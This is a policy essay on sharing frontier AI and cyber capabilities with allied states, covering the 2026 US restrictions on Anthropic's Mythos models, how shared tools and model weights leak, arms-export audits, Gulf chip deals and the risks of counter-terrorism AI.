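American law is therefore weakest on hosted access, where the supplier has the most control. Both analyses treat access to model weights as the clearest case of an export and hosted access as the doubtful one. Yet the administration had already abandoned the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put weights on the control list. It announced that decision in May 2025 and formalized it in November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which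 also tightened limits on rented chips.

### From the NATO summit to the British dispute

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Stanciuc, drawing on Politico, expected the official programme to barely mention access to American models, although European allies were pressing for that access. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that in defence, allies can use any capability available to their adversaries, provided they move first.

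Other governments had their own reasons. The EU wanted to study what Mythos would mean for its security, at a time when experts feared attacks on banks. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said that the EU looked forward to closer talks with Anthropic and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, but that its laws were "not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, wanted trusted partners to help set the controls rather than have them imposed. Both spoke to Axios for *Trump puts allies on notice*, which describes how the White House had begun to judge allies by what they could contribute to America's lead in AI. Japan's interest has to be inferred from its part in the G7 meeting and from the plans to give Japanese organisations access to Mythos.

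Washington then took more control over who got access. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners in their cyber programmes. The White House called participation voluntary. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes how, by September, companies were competing to join an official programme whose terms were unclear to outsiders. The programme applied the phrase "trusted partner", used earlier at Evian, to companies.

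The restrictions reached Britain that month. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with their makers. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's report of 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only, and AISI did not receive it.

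It makes some sense for a country to patch its own systems before showing others a new way to break them, but AISI is less likely to leak than dozens of private companies, and it had been doing work that Washington would otherwise have to do or pay for. In June Anthropic had listed AISI among the testers who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had warned in July that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that everyone would need in a shared crisis.

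The request lasted less than three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters dispatch in the Straits Times, relies on an 11 October report in the Telegraph. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), President Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should stay out of American model development, while Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was trying to make the country a world leader in regulating AI. Britain could hardly do that without early access to American models.

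The reversal settled little beyond Britain's case. Two days later, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* that the administration still hadn't published its framework for frontier models. Allies therefore couldn't check whether the framework allowed companies to share models with foreign governments.

### Did the restriction protect anything?

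The clearest gain was a new filter, which Anthropic trained to block the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised Washington earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to act, the order gave officials the leverage to get all this. But that leverage came from threatening the company's business, and keeping a French bank or a Japanese utility away from the model did nothing to fix the filter.

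It is hard to identify an attack that the ban made more difficult. Anthropic gave eight other models the task at the centre of the dispute, which was to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw. All eight succeeded, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, so a Chinese intelligence officer locked out of Fable 5 could have used Kimi instead. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result, and Rasser warns against presuming that such claims are correct. The company also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, their assessment conflicted with that of another part of the department, which had treated the filters' weakness as an emergency.

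The ban might have stopped misuse that nobody had discovered, since an attack that never happens leaves no record. Even if it did, it gained only 18 days, which is between 5% and 10% of the 6 to 12 months in which Anthropic expected competitors to catch up.

The harm to defenders is also easy to overstate. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes a letter in which more than a hundred technology and security executives told the government that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". But Anthropic said that the order did not affect its other models, so the existing partners probably still had Mythos Preview. They also had a backlog of flaws to deal with, because by Anthropic's own account checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become slower than finding them. The foreign organisations invited on 2 June were worse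 off, because many had probably barely started.

The lasting harm was that allies could no longer predict whether they would keep access, because the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw it again. A hospital can plan for losing a service next year, but not for losing it suddenly on a Friday evening because of a finding it hasn't seen. Rasser proposes a review agency created by law, with responses in proportion to the problem and, eventually, mutual recognition of reviews with allies. The diplomats at Evian could then at least have asked for something more definite than a place on Lutnick's list.

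### Did it push allies towards their own models?

Allies talked about independence that summer. France and Germany issued their declaration on defence software within weeks of the shutdown, but they were mainly worried about depending on Palantir. Arcadia and the Dutch and German replacements for Palantir were all still planned or unfinished, and none would give Europe a substitute for Mythos.

Most of the money and models that people now call "sovereign AI" predate the 2026 restrictions. Abu Dhabi released its Falcon models in 2023. Japan's industry ministry began subsidising computing power for domestic developers in 2024. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres, though the total was a target and much of it was to come from private investors. Governments wanted jobs, models that worked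 well in their own languages and control over sensitive data. Trump and other American officials also encouraged these efforts by scolding Europe for lacking a strong AI industry while restricting its access to American AI.

The June order may have strengthened these motives without starting any of the programmes. A serious attempt to match Mythos would take a great deal of hardware and talent, so even a decision made immediately after the shutdown might have produced little by December. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments had concluded they would work with American suppliers where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere benefits from this view because it sells models to customers looking for an alternative.

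Allied governments nevertheless signed agreements to cooperate with the United States on AI. In late June, with the order still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other inputs for AI. In November, the United States and a group of partners agreed on a declaration to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks linked to China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) counts eight partners, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) counts nine. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade limits. Allies thus agreed to help secure the inputs for American AI without, as far as the reports show, any promise of access to the AI itself.

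The allies' response is weak evidence that restriction drives them to build frontier models, at least over six months. They mostly asked for more access and looked for alternatives where they could find them. RANE warned that American limits could drive foreign customers to Chinese developers. Some allies may never need to build their own models, because an ally that wants a capable cyber model soon can download a Chinese open-weight model far more quickly than it can train one.

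## How do shared capabilities leak, and can conditions prevent it?

A state that shares a capability usually asks the recipient to promise to guard it, use it only for agreed purposes and not pass it on. These promises help only if they cover the ways capabilities actually leak, and several of the best-documented leaks did not involve a recipient breaking a promise.

### Stolen tools

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began locking computers and demanding payment to unlock them. The attackers used an exploit stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's National Audit Office, reports that WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals and similar services. Officials estimated that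 the NHS cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack.

The exploit used in WannaCry was stolen from the NSA itself, as Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* pointed out the week of the attack. Because the NSA was not a recipient of a shared tool, the case is better evidence that cyber weapons are dangerous to keep at all than that they are dangerous to share.

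A more recent theft also took place at the supplier. In February 2026 an American court sentenced a defence contractor's former general manager to more than seven years in prison for selling at least eight components of hacking tools to a Russian broker. He had taken them from the company's secure network over about three years. The contractor meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

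Leaked tools can pass through several hands. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) relays a report that an American contractor built at least part of Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones. Russian state hackers used Coruna against Ukrainians, and it later turned up in ordinary criminal campaigns, according to SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit 'Coruna' Found Powering Global Attacks*. How Coruna left the contractor is still a matter of speculation.

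An equally clear public case of an ally losing an American cyber weapon is hard to find. Allies may guard these weapons well, or they may receive few and say little when something goes wrong. Either way, sharing a weapon adds to the risk of a leak that the supplier already faces.

### Models that anyone can download

Meta, the American company that makes the open-weight Llama models, began offering them for national security work in late 2024, first to American agencies and then to those of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It later extended the offer to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). A defence ministry can download Llama, train it further on secret data and run it on classified computers without sending Meta anything.

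These models were already public, so Meta mostly gave the allies permission to use them. Its licence banned military use and espionage. Even so, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that six researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence. Meta said that any PLA use was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce its terms. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, made the same point about open models in general. Meta's condition therefore restrained the allied ministries that respected it but had little effect on the PLA.

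China may not have gained much. The researchers trained ChatBIT on only 100,000 military dialogue records, and they did not explain how they measured its performance or say whether anyone was using it. Joelle Pineau questioned what they had achieved, though she was then a vice president at Meta and not a neutral judge. Chinese companies have since released far stronger open models, so a PLA researcher starting today does not need an old American one.

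### Learning from a model's answers

A model's skills can also leak through its answers. In distillation, developers train one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation can transfer selected skills cheaply, but it can't reproduce everything the teacher can do, and the student still needs chips to run on.

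On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that the companies had sent millions of requests since late 2024 and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They also alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot had denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model this way.

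China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state-run Global Times, quote the ministry's view that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, and complain that the agencies offered no evidence. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

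The two governments disagree more about permission and scale than about distillation itself. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the American agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research method. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. At talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against outright theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments.

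Military researchers have also used distillation. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, covers more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one case, members of a PLA intelligence and cyber unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work entirely inside military networks. Anthropic warned that distilled models may lose the original's safeguards. A supplier that shares a limited version of a model therefore can't assume that models distilled from it will keep the same limits.

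The companies could do all of this with commercial products and needed no ally's help, so refusing the neutral state in the first section's example would not have stopped them. A restricted model with a few dozen known customers may even leak less this way than a public one, because unusual use is easier to notice, such as a hospital suddenly asking a million questions about mathematics.

### Chips that move on and governments that change

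Chips can leave the United States through illegal sales. In 2025 a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. American prosecutors said the two had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced chips, some of it to China. The Commerce Department has also tightened licensing for countries such as Malaysia, out of worry that buyers abroad will receive chips legally and then pass them on.

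A recipient can also keep everything it received and change sides. Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters in the 1970s, when the shah was a close partner of the United States. After the 1979 revolution, a hostile government flew them against Iraq and kept some in service for decades. The United States could still deny Iran spare parts, which made the aircraft harder to maintain. A stolen or inherited copy of an AI model needs no spare parts, although it falls behind newer models.

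A government's interests can diverge from the supplier's even if it stays in power. To support its warning about data centres abroad, the Carnegie Endowment cites the Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and took sensitive information while Saudi Arabia was an American partner.

### How small risks add up

Suppose a supplier gives the same model weights to several states, and each has a 2% chance of a serious leak per year. The 2% is invented, since nobody has enough cases to measure the real rate. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients over t years is 1 − 0.98^(n × t). One leak is enough to matter, because the thief can copy the weights.

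| Recipients | At least one leak in a year | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| Three, each with a 2% risk | 6% | 17% |
| Fifteen, each with a 2% risk | 26% | 60% |
| Fifteen, with a shared flaw in some years | 18% | 45% |
| Fourteen with a 1% risk and one with 16% | 27% | 61% |
| The same fourteen without the weakest | 13% | 34% |

Leaks may not be independent. Fifteen recipients might all rely on the same security software, so one flaw could expose them all. In the table's third row, such a flaw appears in one year out of twenty and raises every recipient's risk to 21%, while in other years the risk is 1%. The average risk is still 2%. The chance of at least one leak falls to 18% because the leaks cluster, but in a year with the flaw about three recipients lose the weights. After the first theft, further thefts of the weights make little difference. Multiple leaks matter more when the secrets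 differ from country to country, such as the layout of each one's power grid. In practice, a shared flaw would probably also raise the average risk.

Differences in security between recipients matter more for policy. In the last two rows, a single careless recipient accounts for about half of the yearly risk. Dropping that recipient, or giving it hosted access instead, reduces the risk more than making fourteen careful recipients slightly more careful. It is hard to know which recipient is careless, but governments have decades of experience trying to find out.

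### What audits of exported arms have found

The United States makes foreign buyers of its weapons promise to use them for agreed purposes, keep them secure and not transfer them without permission. It checks compliance through end-use monitoring, which requires officials to make at least one routine check in each country every quarter. They also count sensitive items, such as missiles and night-vision devices, by serial number once a year.

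GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations in February 2025. The State Department, which is responsible for investigating them, had reported three to Congress since 2019. It could not show that it had decided whether the law required it to report the rest. Many may have been trivial, but nobody can tell without records. American law bars further sales to a state that has substantially violated its terms, but that threat is weaker if officials rarely reach a finding.

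GAO had found in 2022 that the monitoring also was not designed to detect whether recipients used their weapons for forbidden purposes. It is better at detecting missing weapons. Officials learned of 12 possible violations from the news or social media and 15 from the recipients themselves.

War makes the checks harder. According to Noury (2025), a Pentagon inspector general found that the department had records for only 44% of the specially monitored American weapons in Israel in November 2024, down from 69% before the war in Gaza. Short staffing was one cause. Officials could not track 42 deliveries, containing more than four million munitions, because much of the equipment was already in use.

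A separate State Department programme checks both buyers and shipments in commercial arms sales. Just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. Officials concentrate on deals that look suspicious, so this is not the failure rate for all arms exports. The figure still shows that checks before delivery can catch problems while the supplier can still refuse the sale.

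An annual inventory would reveal a stolen missile but not stolen model weights, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. An inspector could still test whether the recipient's computers are well protected, and could read access logs if the recipient kept them honestly.

### What the supplier can check for itself

Hosted access avoids much of this, because the supplier keeps the weights and the logs, which may show signs of distillation. But logging works worst for the uses governments most want to hide. Kaplan's main selling point for Llama was that secret data need not pass through another company. The PLA researchers had the same concern and judged outside models unsuitable for classified material. An allied intelligence agency will probably have the same concern about Washington. The supplier may therefore have no logs of how an ally chooses targets, even if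 it has excellent logs of how the ally patches hospital systems.

A more modest check on chips is to verify their location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Nvidia announced optional location software in late 2025. This kind of check could show, without an inspector, that a chip sold to Malaysia has left the country. It can't show who is renting the chip or what they are using it for.

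Finally, the supplier can cut off hosted access, as the June 2026 directive showed, or withhold the next delivery of anything the recipient already runs itself.

### The chip deals with the Gulf states

American agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia depend on several of these conditions together. An early test was Microsoft's partnership with G42, the leading Emirati technology company. According to the Carnegie Endowment, G42 reportedly sold its investments in Chinese firms and removed equipment made by China's Huawei, but still faced long delays over American licences. The deal also reportedly included security protocols.

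The later deals were much larger. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of power capacity. The UAE promised to strengthen its protections against diversion of American technology and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi state-backed company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the department's announcement did not spell these out, so outsiders can't judge whether they are stricter than the requirements for arms, which GAO found were loosely enforced.

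These terms deal mainly with chips reaching China. Removing Huawei equipment closes one possible route for espionage, and reporting makes it harder to resell thousands of chips quietly. The terms do much less to restrain the host itself. If a Gulf government took over a data centre, no reporting requirement would stop it, although it would lose the next shipment of chips.

Delay also had a drawback. Emirati sources told the Carnegie Endowment that Beijing used the slow licensing of the Microsoft deal as proof that Washington was an unreliable partner.

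### Do controls only buy time?

Critics of controls argue that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever suppliers do. Matching any given model gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve, even though the most advanced models keep getting more expensive to build. If the cost of matching a model fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that cost $1 billion to create would cost about $12 million after four years, which a small state or a rich criminal group could afford. Anyone willing to wait for an open-weight copy could pay much less.

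Encryption is one capability that governments lost control of. In the 1970s, strong encryption needed expensive machines, and American and British agencies dominated the field. By the 1990s, ordinary people could run it at home, and export controls became very hard to enforce. The spread of encryption did limited harm because it mostly protects its users. Losing control of a model that finds flaws in other people's software would be more worrying.

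Recent estimates put the delay at well under a year for many capabilities. AISI's figure of four to seven months for cyber tasks is the most relevant. Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos in six to twelve months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average across a range of benchmarks. In early 2026 it put the average gap between Chinese and American models at about seven months.

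A leak is less serious if open models soon catch up with the stolen one. With fifteen recipients and a 2% yearly risk for each, the chance of a leak in the first six months is about 14%. If open models catch up after six months, a leak halfway through gives the thief a three-month head start. The 60% figure for three years therefore overstates the danger from any one model, though a supplier that shares each new model takes the same risk each time.

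But the delay depends partly on leaks. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. If distillation is the main reason, better access controls could lengthen the delay considerably. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If distillation is only one factor, Chinese developers would keep closing the gap even without answers from American models.

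Even a few months' notice helps only if defenders act on it. When the NSA realised that its exploit had been stolen, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017, before the thieves published the exploit. Schneier (2017), in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, credits this warning with preventing a true disaster. WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch was released, and every NHS organisation it infected was running unpatched or outdated software. The health service's digital agency had sent urgent alerts in March and April, but the government had no formal way to check whether anyone had acted on them. None of the 88 trusts the agency inspected before the attack had passed.

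Controls can also slow defenders down. Suppose defenders with the best model fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. If attackers catch up after six months, defenders will have fixed 47% by then. Now suppose a strict control doubles the delay to a year but keeps the model from many defenders, so that they fix only 5% a month. They will have fixed 46% when attackers catch up. The supplier has doubled its lead, but its allies are no safer. These rates are invented too, but this is the comparison to make before restricting a defensive tool. The result would differ for a tool that mostly helps attackers, since allies would lose little protection without it.

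### Control, diffusion or leverage

The three American export strategies that the Carnegie Endowment described treat this delay differently. Supporters of control want to preserve it by keeping advanced chips, large data centres and model weights within a club of the United States, the other four Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) and perhaps Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and some other democracies. India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the UAE would be excluded. If seven foreign members each had a 2% chance of a leak each year, the club would have about a 13% chance. That is half the figure for fifteen, and these members probably have better security than most.

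Supporters of diffusion doubt that the delay is worthwhile. They point to American limits on satellite exports, which may have helped foreign rivals grow, and to Britain's attempts to keep textile machinery at home during the Industrial Revolution. They also think early sales are hard to reverse, because customers who have built their systems on American technology will find it expensive to switch. This is a good argument for selling cloud services and ordinary software, but it is much weaker for the weights of a new hacking model, because the danger there comes from being first to spread the technology.

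Supporters of leverage want the United States to bargain while it still has something scarce to sell, but they disagree about what it should ask for. AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe want concessions on AI security. In exchange for chips, a state might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights, check who uses its data centres and keep a register of its chips. Others would ask for votes at the United Nations, favourable trade terms or an end to military exercises with China.

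Leverage fits the Gulf deals best, and its narrow version seems better than the broad one. A government that uses its bargaining power to win a UN vote has less left to demand guards and inspections. It may also misjudge how much power it has, since a buyer that can get adequate chips or models from China has less reason to accept intrusive terms. The supplier must then be willing to enforce what it negotiates, and to do so it needs more inspectors and clearer records than the United States has had for its missiles.

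## Should states share AI for counter-terrorism?

Conditions on a transfer are hardest to enforce when the recipient works in secret, and most counter-terrorism work is secret. Counter-terrorism is also one of the few areas where governments hostile to each other have a common enemy. In early 2024 ISIS-K, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan, carried out mass killings in Iran and then in Russia. The United States had warned both governments beforehand. A state with advanced AI could keep sending such warnings, or it could hand over AI tools for finding plots.

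### What the tools do

Much counter-terrorism work consists of sorting through information. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, describes systems that transcribe a phone call, translate the transcript and give it a threat score. An officer with 10,000 calls to review can then start with the 50 that scored highest. Similar software looks for unusual purchases, money transfers and journeys. Other models follow vehicles in drone and satellite images, or pick out online posts that glorify attacks or recruit for a terrorist group.

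Face matching differs from threat scoring because it usually compares a camera image with photographs of people the police already want. A correct match identifies a person but gives no information about what that person intends. A threat score is a guess about intentions, which are much harder to check than identity.

Public evidence that these tools prevent attacks is thin. Subrahmanian wants independent experts to audit suppliers' claims, but gives no detection or error rates for sorting calls, tracing money or matching faces. Subrahmanian's essay also cites Meta's claim to have invested billions of dollars and to have nearly 40,000 people working on safety and security, but these figures measure effort, not how much terrorist propaganda the company catches. Reports from the war with Iran suggest that Maven is fast at targeting, but they don't show how many targets were correct. Privacy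 International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* can often describe only how intelligence agencies are likely to be using AI, because the agencies disclose so little.

A count of foiled plots wouldn't settle the matter either, because an agency would have to show that its officers would have missed those plots without the software. A tool may also do worse abroad than at home. One trained mostly on Arabic phone calls may misjudge a call in Tajik.

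### Why an accurate system mostly flags innocent people

Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are plotting attacks, and that a system correctly classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of everyone else. It flags 990 plotters, but it also flags 1% of the other 9,999,000 people, or about 100,000. Only about 1% of the people it flags are plotters. This is known as the base-rate problem. When plotters are rare, even a small error rate among innocent people produces far more false alarms than there are plotters.

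| Who the system checks | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million people, 1,000 of them plotters | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 10 million people, 100 of them plotters | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| Everyone flagged among the 1,000-plotter population, using a second, independent system | 980 | 1,000 | 49% |
| 10,000 contacts of known members, 500 of them plotters | 495 | 95 | 84% |

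The same system does far better once ordinary police work has narrowed the search, as with the 10,000 contacts. A second system also helps, but only if it makes different mistakes. If both rely on phone records, both may flag an innocent man because he and a bomb-maker call the same barber.

Analysts can still use a list on which 99% of the people are innocent, because it cuts the number they must look at to find one plotter from 10,000 to about 100. If a first look at each file takes half an hour, the whole list takes about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 30 people. An innocent person probably loses little beyond some privacy if the analyst closes and deletes their file. But arresting everyone on the list would jail about 100 innocent people for each plotter, and a state cannot reverse a mistaken air strike.

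Agencies also have a reason to accept many false alarms. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) explains that programs searching for rare but very dangerous people have to avoid missing them, so they also flag innocent people. Someone then has to narrow the list. According to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), the EU's highest court allows automated screening of passenger records partly because it relies on human reviewers to deal with false positives. But Subrahmanian warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when the evidence is weak. If reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the innocent people on the list as suspects, they pass on 5,000 of them along with at most 990 plotters.

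The travel-surveillance researchers found that people in Finland were surprisingly willing to accept false positives, and suggest that this may reflect Finns' high trust in the police. People have less reason to accept false positives in a country where the police beat suspects. The supplier of a counter-terrorism system can lower its error rate, but the recipient decides what happens to the people the system flags.

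### The case for sharing

Terrorists cross borders, so one country's police can protect another country's citizens. Turkish officials cited in *What happened when CIA tried to work with the Russians* said that at least two of the men who attacked the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow had recently been in Istanbul and flew to Russia on the same plane. Better screening in Turkey might have protected Russians. London, who wrote the piece and once ran the CIA's counter-terrorism work in South Asia, also argues that a successful attack anywhere helps a group raise money and recruit people it can later use against the United States.

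Terrorist groups also look for places where the government is too weak to stop them. Helping such a government is cheaper than sending an army, but the government may be an unattractive partner. ISIS-K, for example, has thousands of members and is the Taliban's main military threat, according to Newsday (2024). The Taliban government therefore has the best chance of using AI against ISIS-K inside Afghanistan.

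Sharing could also deter states that sponsor terrorists, because a sponsor usually hopes that the victim won't know whom to punish. Suppose retaliation would do 100 units of damage to the sponsor. If the sponsor thinks the victim has a 40% chance of tracing the attack to it, its expected damage is 40. If better intelligence raises that chance to 70%, the expected damage rises to 70 without any additional weapons.

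The American political scientists Lieber and Press argued in a 2013 Belfer Center paper, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, that a state could not expect to hand terrorists a nuclear bomb and stay anonymous. In the decade of terrorist incidents they studied, investigators identified the perpetrators of 97% of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on a major ally's territory. The rate was 73% for attacks worldwide that killed more than 100 people and 40% for attacks that killed at most four, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Lieber and Press credited the identifications to phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine police work and tips from allies, and AI could speed up several of these.

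A rate of 97% leaves little room for improvement, however, so AI would probably help most with smaller attacks and in countries with weaker police. Those rates also measure how often investigators identified the attackers, not how often they found the attackers' sponsor. Lieber and Press thought finding the sponsor would be easy after a nuclear attack, since few states sponsor terrorism and only one of those, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. But many more states could supply explosives or a hacking tool.

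Good evidence may not change what a government says, either. The Islamic State claimed the Crocus attack and American officials said ISIS-K alone was responsible, but President Putin tried to blame Ukraine.

### Who counts as a terrorist?

A state that receives AI for counter-terrorism decides whom to search for with it. Software that finds a bomb-maker's associates from their calls and faces can find a labour organiser's associates in the same way. RFE/RL's *U.S. Warning To Russia Reportedly Named Crocus Concert Hall* reports that critics accuse Russia's security services of often prosecuting political opinions as "terrorism" or "extremism". US terrorist listings don't settle who should be treated as a terrorist either. In December 2024 the United States began sharing intelligence on the Islamic State with Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), which had just taken power in Syria and had been on the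 US list of terrorist organisations since 2018.

Researchers know more about who buys surveillance AI than about what the buyers do with it. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, began with the bibliography of Steven Feldstein's 2019 Carnegie Endowment report, which had 1,300 entries covering 75 importing countries. They could confirm an AI trade deal in only 313 of those entries, so they also searched company websites and news reports. They ended up with 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, of which Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215.

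Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI on average than other countries, probably because they are richer. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technology, such as robotics. On that comparison, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports did not favour autocracies and weak democracies in this way. Some American companies banned sales to such governments, but that doesn't explain the result, because the pattern of American exports was similar before the bans began in 2018.

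The timing of imports is the more worrying part of the evidence. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI that year. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. But the measure of unrest counts violent attacks as well as protests, so some of these governments may have been responding to real terrorism.

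Elections also tended to become less free and fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the AI caused this, because a government that wants more control may both buy it and harass the opposition. They found a similar but less certain decline where such governments bought American AI, which suggests that changing the supplier wouldn't remove the danger. Among the heavier buyers of Chinese AI during unrest, 1 country in 21 became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 in 23 among the lighter buyers. That gap would nearly vanish if two more of the heavier buyers and two fewer of the lighter buyers had become consolidated democracies.

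The study relies on publicly disclosed deals, so it probably misses most transfers between intelligence services. It still gives suppliers reason to be more suspicious of a request for face-matching software made during a year of mass protests.

Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, raises the same problem. It isn't an AI system, but NSO sells it to governments to fight terrorism and serious crime, and it gives them access to a phone's messages, microphone and camera. In 2021 a group of news organisations and Amnesty International investigated a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which they believed NSO's customers had selected. The people on the list included journalists and human rights activists. Amnesty's laboratory examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection on 23 and of attempted infection on 14. Such a small, unrepresentative group of phones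 can't show how common misuse is, and NSO denied that the list was of its customers' targets. But the export licences NSO needed from Israel's defence ministry did not prevent these cases.

### When the recipient has other priorities

A government can also accept help against terrorists while caring more about something else. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal pays an agent to do a job, but the two want different things and the principal can't see everything the agent does. Biddle (2017), in *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations*, applies the idea to American programmes that train and equip foreign forces. Washington usually worries about terrorists or hostile neighbours, whereas the ruler it helps may worry more about a coup.

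Iraq is Biddle's most expensive example. The United States spent more than $25 billion on Iraq's security forces from 2003 to 2011, but Iraqi leaders promoted loyal officers over competent ones and tolerated corruption to keep them loyal. In June 2014 the army collapsed at Mosul against a much smaller Islamic State force.

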